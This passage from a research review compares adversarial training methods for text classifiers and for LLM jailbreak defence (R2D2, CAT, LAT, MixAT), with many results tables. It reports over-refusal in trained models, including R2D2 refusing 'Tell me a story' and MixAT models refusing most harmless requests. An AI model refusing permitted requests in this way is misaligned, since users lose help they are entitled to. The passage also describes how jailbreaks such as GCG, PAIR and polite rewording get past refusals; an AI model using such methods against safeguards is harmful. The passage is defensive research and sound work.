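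They then counted an attack as valid only if all its replacements were valid, and assumed that each replacement's validity was independent of the others. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, two are both valid about 6% of the time and three are all valid about 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed gives roughly 4% valid attacks for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

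That is a strict standard for preserving meaning. Changing "Friday" to "Saturday" in a restaurant review would fail it, even though the review would be just as positive and its label would stay the same. The workers' answers also depend heavily on the instructions. In a trial run, many workers accepted pairs like "good" and "bad", so the researchers had to add a note explaining that fitting the same context was not enough.

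Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people still give altered reviews the expected label. They used more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Each of 378 adults labelled five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. The 28% error rate on altered reviews overstates the attacks' effect, since people also disagreed with 11% of the original labels.

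| Attack | Reviews that people labelled as expected (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Single replacements rated as preserving meaning (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 7% |
| PSO | 63.5% | Not tested |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% |

The two studies rank the four attacks they share in the same order, so the ranking is fairly trustworthy. The levels they report differ because a review can lose much of its exact meaning and keep its sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no link between the number of changed words and the share of correct labels, so multiplying the odds for each replacement, as Hauser and colleagues did, would probably overestimate the number of wrong labels. In natural language inference, by contrast, a small change in meaning can change the answer, which may be why Sinha and colleagues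 found correct labels on only 51% of the TextFooler examples they checked.

In sentiment tests, wrong labels affect results under TextFooler the least and results under BAE and PSO the most. People labelled the reviews altered by BAE hardly more accurately than by guessing. In the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, PGD training raised PSO's success rate on IMDB by 20 points. Some of those extra successes may be cases where the review's meaning changed and the model was right to change its prediction, although IMDB reviews are much longer than the ones people judged here.

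### What wrong labels do in training

A search for the highest loss tends to select mislabelled texts. If a good model gives "positive" a probability of 0.05 for the "unconvincing" review, the loss under the old label is 3.0. A genuine adversarial example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.40 has a loss of 0.92, so the search selects the mislabelled text, and training then pushes the model hardest towards calling it positive. In Ivgi and Berant's user study, people also made more mistakes on versions found by search than on random versions from the same attack space.

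What the model has wrongly learned can then raise its measured robustness if it is tested with the same attack. If TextFooler produces "unconvincing" again, a model trained to ignore that word keeps its answer and counts as robust. Hauser and colleagues nearly demonstrated this. During training they replaced up to 40% of the words, starting with the most influential, and deliberately favoured looser synonyms. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, while clean accuracy changed by less than half a point.

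Adding TextFooler examples made offline did worse, with attack success rates of 56.2% and 95.1%. Online training did better on AG News (34.5%) but worse on Yelp (59.5%), where the researchers stopped it early to save time. Online training took 29 times as long as the random replacements on AG News and 12 times as long on Yelp.

On AG News, the median word that TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted appeared 18 times. Many attacks evidently succeed because the new word is rare in the training data. Random replacements supply such words without any search, which may help explain why they work so well and why Ivgi and Berant found that a dozen random versions could match one found by search.

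### Stopping short of the decision boundary

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, trained BERT on SST-2 using only adversarial sentences, each with its original label. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly but labelled only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly.

Guessing between two labels would score 50%, so the model had learned something close to the reverse of the task. Wrong labels alone could cause this only if most of the labels were wrong. A likelier cause is that every successful example contains words that led an ordinary model to the wrong answer. A new model can fit such data by learning to associate those words with the opposite label. The ordinary model was right 92.4% of the time, so a model that always gave the opposite answer would score 7.6%, not far from the observed score.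 Hauser and colleagues' word counts fit this account. On Yelp, 73% of the words that TextFooler removed were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 45% of the words it inserted.

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues undo the last word replacement. Suppose the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.60, then 0.40 as a program replaces three words. The version at 0.40 has crossed the decision boundary, the line between one predicted label and the other. They train on the version at 0.60, which they call a "friendly" example. A model trained only on friendly examples scored about 93% on unaltered sentences.

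This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because some of the recovery comes from training on ordinary data again. When an attack succeeds with a single replacement, as must happen fairly often on short sentences, undoing that replacement restores the original sentence.

In practice, researchers mix adversarial examples with the original data, which does much less harm. The next table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2, first on clean text and then under the TextBugger attack.

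| Added text examples | No embedding shifts | One-step shifts | FreeLB++ with 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% / 38.5% | 92.5% / 39.6% | 93.4% / 47.4% |
| Adversarial | 92.2% / 42.0% | 91.3% / 42.7% | 90.9% / 51.5% |
| Friendly | 92.7% / 44.4% | 92.8% / 49.0% | 92.7% / 53.8% |

Adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on their own but by 2.5 points in combination with FreeLB++. Friendly examples gave higher accuracy than adversarial ones in every comparison, both on clean text and under attack.

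Combining friendly text with embedding shifts is also the most promising approach here for anyone who wants to use both methods. On IMDB, friendly examples with one-step shifts reached 58.3% under TextFooler, compared with 49.8% for 30-step FreeLB++ alone and 34.6% for ordinary augmentation with adversarial text. Zhu and colleagues made the friendly examples offline, which limited the computation needed for the search.

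They suspect that a long embedding shift can do the same kind of damage as a text that crosses the boundary too far. Raising FreeLB++ from 30 steps to 50 cut clean accuracy on SST-2 from 93.4% to 92.0% and did not improve accuracy under TextFooler. On IMDB, clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. With embeddings, such damage can be detected only by a later fall in accuracy.

### Stricter filters and weaker attacks

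One response is to filter the substitutes more strictly. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and added a grammar checker. They set the two similarity thresholds at the point where people agreed that the meaning was preserved. The average rating rose to about 4 on all three review datasets, but the attack nearly stopped working.

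| Attack success rate against BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| With stricter filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised the success rate on MR to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. The choice of search mattered much less. On MR with the strict filters, a genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 10.6%, though the genetic search ran the model about 160 times as often.

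Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compares each new version of a sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift a little at every step. When they made it compare with the original, at the same similarity threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

BERT's weakness is still real. One surviving attack changed "film" to "films" in a sentence advising people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, which flipped BERT's answer from negative to positive. Strict filters also discard valid replacements, including some words that people accepted despite their lower similarity scores.

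Offline adversarial training did not significantly improve robustness even when the examples had clean labels. From 9,595 MR training sentences, the original TextFooler made 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version made 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data separately. The original version's examples lowered clean accuracy and the strict version's raised it slightly, but neither set significantly changed the model's robustness to either attack. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* also reports no gain from adversarial training, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported a modest one on MR. There may have been too few strict examples to help.

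Ivgi and Berant's filters seem a reasonable compromise, because on long reviews they kept nearly all labels valid and the attacks still found many failures. The gain from online training on those reviews is therefore the best evidence that text-space training fixes real errors.

### When the attack only loses its way

A defence can appear to work by hiding the probability changes that guide a search program, even if the same adversarial texts still fool the model.

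Suppose a classifier's raw score for "positive" is 3.0 above its score for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.953. Replacing one word reduces the lead to 2.0 (a probability of 0.881), while replacing a different word instead reduces it only to 2.9 (0.948). An attacker can see that the first replacement lowers the probability more.

Dividing every score by a temperature of 0.05 before converting the scores to probabilities makes the leads 60, 40 and 58. A computer rounds all three probabilities to exactly 1, so the attacker can no longer use them to choose. But the model still picks the label with the higher score, so it is no harder to fool than before. A very high temperature also hides the differences, by pushing both labels' probabilities towards 0.5.

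Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much this can inflate a score. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence does not match how often it is right. They corrected the confidence as follows:

1. Find the temperature that minimises the model's loss on unaltered, labelled examples.
2. Divide the model's scores by that temperature and attack the rescaled model.
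3. Give the adversarial texts to the original model, without rescaling.

Every text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, because rescaling never changes the predicted label. Rescaling requires the raw scores, so an attacker who sees only the final label could not do it directly.

The table shows accuracy under attack for DeBERTa on MR, before and after this correction. DeepWordBug is an attack that makes spelling changes.

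| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no correction needed | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised afterwards | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Ordinary with gradient normalisation | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% |
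| ASCC with gradient normalisation | 54.3% → 15.1% | 64.0% → 23.5% | 67.4% → 26.8% |

Under these three attacks, the inflated scores were about two and a half to three times those of the ordinary model, and nearly all of that gain disappeared. The effect was smaller under BAE, where the accuracy of the PGD model with gradient normalisation fell from 39.9% to 33.7%.

DDi-AT is an adversarial training method from image recognition that Raina and colleagues adapted to text. They traced the extreme confidence of the models it trains to gradient normalisation, which rescales gradients to a standard length. Normally, updates shrink as a model's loss approaches zero. Rescaling probably keeps them large, so training keeps widening the gaps between the model's scores long after it has the right answers. Adding the same step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, also made the model look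 robust.

Without that step, PGD and ASCC did not make the model extremely confident. Its average confidence on unaltered text was about 97.5%, compared with 97.1% after ordinary training. So there is no reason to dismiss every published PGD or FreeLB result as illusory, but a result can be misleading because of training details that a paper may mention only briefly.

The ordinary correction is not always enough. For a model made extremely underconfident, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2% before the correction and 31.5% after it. Raina and colleagues then chose the temperature at which the attack did best on a separate set of texts, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. Choosing the temperature this way takes much longer because they have to repeat the attack at each one they try.

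Randomised defences can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Hauser and colleagues took adversarial texts made against their model, swapped words at random to make eight versions of each, and added up the model's scores. Attack success fell below 5%, but they did not let the attacker search against the whole system, so the result shows only that texts made before the defence was added rarely worked afterwards. SAFER's high score with voting in Li and colleagues' benchmark raises a similar concern.

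### The two approaches after calibration

Raina and colleagues also compared training on added adversarial texts with embedding-space training, after correcting the models' confidence. They made the added texts with DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Readers can usually recognize a misspelled word, so more of these examples probably kept their correct label than would have with word substitutions. The last row shows a method that uses no adversarial examples and instead divides the scores by 200 during training but not afterwards.

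| Training, with gradient normalisation | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| PGD | 88.6% | 33.7% | 17.7% | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 33.6% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Adversarial text | 87.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 37.4% |
| High temperature | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

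Training on adversarial text beat the three embedding-space methods under every attack, but by a wide margin only under the attack used to generate its training examples. Under the other attacks, it beat the best of the three by 1 to 3 points, which is within or close to the variation between runs.

The corrected results for FreeLB, ASCC and adversarial text match, to two decimal places, the uncorrected results that Raina and colleagues give for versions trained without gradient normalisation. Separately trained models are unlikely to agree this closely, so some of these figures may be copies, and the small differences deserve little weight.

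High-temperature training did better than all four adversarial methods under the three attacks that none of them had trained on. Raina and colleagues explain that dividing the model's scores by a large number during training makes the model push them further apart to compensate, so an attacker must change the text more to reverse the answer. This training also leaves the model extremely confident once the division stops, so a test without calibration would exaggerate the benefit. The large lead of Wang and Lin's TTSO++, which also changes the temperature in training, is therefore probably only partly real.

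### Which approach each doubt affects more

Wrong labels are mainly a problem for text-space training, because they enter the training data as well as the test. Embedding-space training largely avoids wrong training labels when the perturbation radius is small, though larger perturbations may reintroduce them. Wrong labels in the test make both kinds of model look less robust than they are, but they can make a text-trained model look more robust if the test repeats the substitutions it learned to ignore.

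Either approach can produce a miscalibrated model, because the miscalibration in these experiments came from gradient normalisation, which researchers can add to any training method. Embedding-space methods may be more prone to it in practice, because they more often change how the model updates its parameters. But an overconfident model would create an additional problem for online text-space training, because the search for adversarial examples would rely on the same flattened signal and might add weak examples to the training data.

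The three studies from 2025 and 2026 left out text-space training, so they do not repeat the comparison with either fault corrected. Wang and Lin also used the attacks' default settings, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did when they found many doubtful labels. Yang and colleagues trained their model for 30 epochs, which could have made it overconfident. Their test with the gradient-based attack GBDA may not rule this out, because extreme confidence can also flatten gradients.

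Correcting both faults would take little computation or money. Calibration fits a single number per model, using unaltered texts. The price of labelling can be estimated from the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who paid online participants £3 each for a questionnaire in which they labelled ten reviews and answered many other questions. At that rate, three people could label each of 1,000 altered reviews for about £900.

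## Text-space and embedding-space training of large language models

A classifier assigns an input one of a few labels, so an attack succeeds only if it changes the label. A large language model generates its answer one token at a time, and any harmful request has countless possible harmful replies and acceptable refusals. Researchers who train one against jailbreaks therefore have to choose what it should generate instead of a harmful reply. They also have to keep it from refusing harmless requests.

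Attackers alter harmful requests in two main ways. Some attacks, such as PAP, PAIR and TAP, rephrase the request, often using another language model. Others add a string of tokens optimised to make a harmful reply more likely. These strings usually look like gibberish, and GCG is the best-known attack that uses them.

### A loss with three parts

Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y_s. The attack looks for the altered request x̂ that makes ŷ most likely, so it pulls the model towards one particular wrong answer. Training then minimises the average of

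$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first part makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third keeps the good answer y_u likely for an ordinary request x_u from a separate dataset. Without this third part, the model could do well on the first two by refusing everything.

Suppose an altered request gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.50 and the refusal a probability of 0.10. The first two parts are −0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 1.61. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.60, the parts become −3.00 and 0.51, and the sum falls to −2.49. Real replies have many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.

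The first part of the loss is log p, where p is the probability of the harmful reply. It has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as p approaches zero, so training could go on suppressing a reply that the model would never write anyway. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the three-part loss in *HarmBench*, avoided this by using −log(1 − p), which levels off at zero. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tried this version in embedding-space training but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They went back to log p and set a cut-off, beyond which any further change counts for only a thousandth as much.

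### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to train on GCG's optimised strings, but GCG took about 20 minutes to attack one request on an A100 GPU. Their method, R2D2, attacks eight requests at each of 500 training steps. Starting every attack from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, so they kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
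2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Calculate the three-part loss and update the model.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

This is online augmentation in which each search resumes where it last stopped. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

R2D2 is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A separate model classified an attack as successful if the reply carried out the harmful request or clearly tried to. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, two of the most robust open models at the time.

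R2D2 helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG, including PAIR and TAP. Yoo and Qi had found much the same with A2T on short texts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search for strings with gradient steps on the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

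1. Look up the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful reply more likely, keeping each token's shift within a radius ε.
3. Calculate the first two parts of the loss on the shifted embeddings, with "Sorry, I can't do that" as the refusal. Calculate the third part on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model and continue with new requests.

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The limit applies to each token separately, unlike FreeLB's limit on the whole text.

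A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a copy from before training and measures how much more strongly the model now favours the refusal:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here p₀ is the copy's probability given the unshifted request. Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting, so it moves h towards a fixed target instead of increasing it without limit. If β is 0.25, the target is 2, which means the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply should be e², or about 7.4, times the copy's odds.

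Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with CAT, and on average text attacks succeeded less often against each of them. The embedding shifts seem to be responsible, because CAPO training without them did not make Gemma 2B, the model they tested, more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models.

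It is less clear whether CAT is more robust than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and on 40% against R2D2. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested the released versions of both models and got the opposite result, with PAIR succeeding on 42.5% of requests against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Two more runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 17.5% and 5% of requests. Both teams used only 40 requests, which is too few for a single run of PAIR to rank the two methods.

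CAT takes less computation than R2D2, though the difference is smaller than CAT's designers claim. They estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as much, but that ratio is for CAPO and assumes 2,000 steps of R2D2 training. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. The gap may be even smaller in practice. Dékány and colleagues used CAT to train Zephyr in about 13 GPU-hours on A100s, a tenth of what R2D2 took. CAT adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which probably explains part of the difference.

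### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. Each layer of a transformer reads a vector for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. A perturbation partway through the model changes what earlier layers have computed about the request, such as its topic or purpose, and not just the representation of its words.

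Casper, Schulze and colleagues introduced this approach for models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They tested it on classifiers and text generators, against unfamiliar attacks and against trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data. Their attack was untargeted, meaning it raised the loss on the right answer without aiming at a particular wrong one. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the training made models more likely to forget their triggers in some cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues developed a targeted version, which aims at specific harmful behaviour, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024).

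Dékány and colleagues had mixed results with the targeted version. They tried each request in its plain form and with six attacks, and measured the share of requests for which at least one of the seven inputs worked. This share was 40% for a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 82.5% for CAT. It was 67.5% when they trained the same model themselves with the public code. On Zephyr, one version of LAT hardly helped (97.5%). Another reduced the share to 52.5% but also cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 56% to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

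### Shifting the embeddings of adversarial text

CAT cannot cover most rephrasings directly, because they usually change the number of tokens. Training on rephrased text covers some of them, but only at isolated points. Dékány and colleagues combined the two in a method called MixAT, which first rephrases a harmful request and then shifts the embeddings of the new text:

$$N(x)=\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

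R(x) is the set of rephrasings generated with PAP. In the standard setting, half of the training batches use shifted rephrasings and half use shifted plain requests.

They compared this with an alternating version, DualAT, in which each batch contains either unshifted rephrasings or shifted plain requests. The table gives results for Zephyr. The first five columns show how often attacks succeeded on 40 HarmBench requests, and the fifth combines all seven kinds of input. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered. These requests come from XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

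| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, released model | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rephrasings alone | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
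| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT, examples made once | 7.5% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT resisted optimised strings and most human jailbreaks but often failed on rephrased requests, while training on rephrasings had largely the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each method alone left about 70% or more of the requests open to at least one attack, so it makes sense that combining them helped so much.

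The main text of *MixAT* gives 12.5% for MixAT instead of 15%. The lower figure apparently excludes human jailbreaks, since it matches another result in the paper that excludes them.

Generating new examples during training also seems to matter. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which an attack worked rose from 15% to 25%. On Llama 3 8B, it rose from 25% to 55% (the paper's text gives 52.5%). Ivgi and Berant had found a similar advantage for online search on IMDB.

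The next table shows how results on Zephyr changed with the share of training based on rephrased text. Each cell gives the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, then the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Share based on rephrased text | MixAT | DualAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (CAT on a shorter schedule) | 75.0% / 45.6% | 75.0% / 45.6% |
| 20% | 20.0% / 52.4% | 72.5% / 48.0% |
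| 50% | 15.0% / 74.0% | 22.5% / 47.2% |
| 80% | 12.5% / 86.4% | 20.0% / 60.4% |
| 100% | 12.5% / 93.6% | 77.5% / 94.0% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that embedding shifts add something to adversarial text. Both models trained only on rephrased requests, and the only intended difference was that MixAT also shifted the embeddings. Attacks worked on 12.5% of requests with the shifts and 77.5% without them, while both models answered about the same number of harmless requests. The first row shows that the rephrasings matter just as much, because attacks still worked on 75% of requests when the same kind of shift was applied to plain requests.

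MixAT also beat DualAT at eight of the nine mixtures that Dékány and colleagues tested between these extremes. This is better evidence than the 7.5-point gap at the standard setting, which is a difference of only three requests out of 40.

### How much 40 requests can show

The test has 40 requests, so each success changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. MixAT's 15% is six requests, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. The interval for DualAT's nine requests is about 12% to 38%, so this test alone is not enough to distinguish the two methods.

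The attacks' random choices add further noise. Dékány and colleagues repeated most of the attacks three times against the same two Zephyr models. At least one attack worked on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests for CAT, and on 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for MixAT. They also tested 240 requests, leaving out human jailbreaks and GCG, which would have needed about six days of GPU time per model. At least one attack worked on 56.2% of these requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The large gap between CAT and MixAT is therefore reliable on this model, but smaller differences between methods are not.

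The result also depends on how the model is run. By default, Dékány and colleagues store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory. When they trained and ran the models at higher precision, CAT's figure rose from 67.5% to 90% and MixAT's from 15% to 22.5%. The standard test also generates one reply per altered request, although an attacker can ask again. For Llama 3 8B trained with MixAT, choosing words more randomly hardly changed GCG's average success rate but increased the chance that at least one of ten replies would be harmful.

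### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a frozen program. Models trained to refuse under attack are prone to it, and ordinary benchmarks can easily miss it.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". The polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request. Harmful requests in the training data are mostly short commands, and the model had evidently learned to refuse requests for their grammar as well as their content. This may have inflated its measured robustness on HarmBench, whose requests have the same form. When Dékány and colleagues used harmful requests from XSTest instead, PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% to 87.5%.

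R2D2 had looked useful partly because of how researchers tested it. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Safety tests included the template, but standard knowledge tests left it out, so they didn't measure the model as users would encounter it. With the template, R2D2's score on MMLU fell from 56.1% to 47.8%, while the undefended Zephyr model's score fell by less than one percentage point.

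MixAT caused much more over-refusal on most other models than on Zephyr. As in the previous table, each cell gives the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, followed by the share of harmless requests answered.

| Model | No defence | CAT | Rephrasings alone | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% / 99.2% | 95.0% / 68.8% | 100% / 85.2% | 52.5% / 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
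| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 94.4% | 82.5% / 73.2% | 67.5% / 92.4% | 12.5% / 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | 100% / 92.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

MixAT was the most robust method on every model, but three of the five models refused more than half of the harmless requests. A model can become harder to jailbreak by refusing more often, so some of these gains came with a large loss of usefulness. The summary of *MixAT* reports an attack success rate below 20%, but the rate was not that low for Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

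On Qwen2.5 14B, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, which rates written answers, fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100. A multiple-choice test evidently does not detect most of the damage to a chat model's usefulness.

The Zephyr results suggest that training on more rephrased text could reduce over-refusal. As the share of rephrased text in MixAT rose from 0% to 100%, the share of harmless requests answered increased from 45.6% to 93.6%. Over-refusal may come mainly from shifting the embeddings of short, plain harmful requests, since these look most like harmless ones. But repeated MixAT runs at the standard setting ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% on this measure, and nobody has reported results at the 100% setting for the other models.

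Developers can also weaken the effect of adversarial training afterwards. CAT and MixAT store what the model learns during this training in a small set of added parameters, and multiplying these by a number below 1 makes the model less robust but more helpful. Dékány and colleagues found that, on Zephyr, factors of 0.5 to 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of helpfulness.

### Training costs

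Dékány and colleagues estimated what each method would cost on rented GPUs for Zephyr, using the published training time for R2D2.

| Method | GPUs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| Rephrasings alone | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | $9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |

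Training with MixAT takes less time than training with CAT only because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760. Each step takes about one and a half times as long. Adding GCG strings to just 10% of the training examples made training nearly eight times slower, even though the search for each string was shorter than in the tests. Rephrasing is therefore a much faster way to produce adversarial text than optimising strings.

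All these sums are small for an organisation that trains language models. Cost was a major objection to online search on IMDB, but it is a weaker objection to text-space training of large language models if a language model can write useful adversarial text in a single attempt.

### A theory of why embedding shifts help against text

CAT protects against some altered texts that lie far outside the region it trains on. In April 2026, Fu and Wang offered a mathematical explanation of this based on a much simpler model.

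The model receives a prompt with N solved examples of a linear function, each with an input and its answer, followed by a new input. It has to infer the function from the examples and predict the answer for the new input. An embedding matrix converts each input to an embedding. During training, an attacker shifts the embedding of every solved example by up to ε. During testing, an attacker instead changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ each, which represents adding a string to the end of a jailbreak prompt.

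Fu and Wang prove that the model's expected error under this attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

Here d is the embedding dimension, and the σ values are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The error bound falls as ε grows. If the smallest singular value is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17, which divides the first term by 8.5.

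The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a one-layer transformer with linear attention, and its only task is linear regression on normally distributed inputs.
- Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.
- The parameters start from a special symmetric arrangement.
- An embedding has no more dimensions than an input does.

In the last of these, a token counts as an input with one dimension per vocabulary word, so ordinary language models would meet the condition. The others are much further from practice.

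A smaller bound on error under attack also does not guarantee a useful model. According to Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A regression model that always answers zero cannot be manipulated, but it ignores the examples in its prompt, so it is as unhelpful as a chatbot that refuses every request. Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in Gemma 2B, where a larger ε made the model more robust but less useful.

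The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values both weaken robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT, and called the result ER-CAT. They measured usefulness by how often another language model chose the trained model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success: CAT → ER-CAT | PAIR success: CAT → ER-CAT | Answers preferred: untrained, CAT, ER-CAT |
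|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 86.7%, 67.5%, 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 64.0%, 41.8%, 40.4% |

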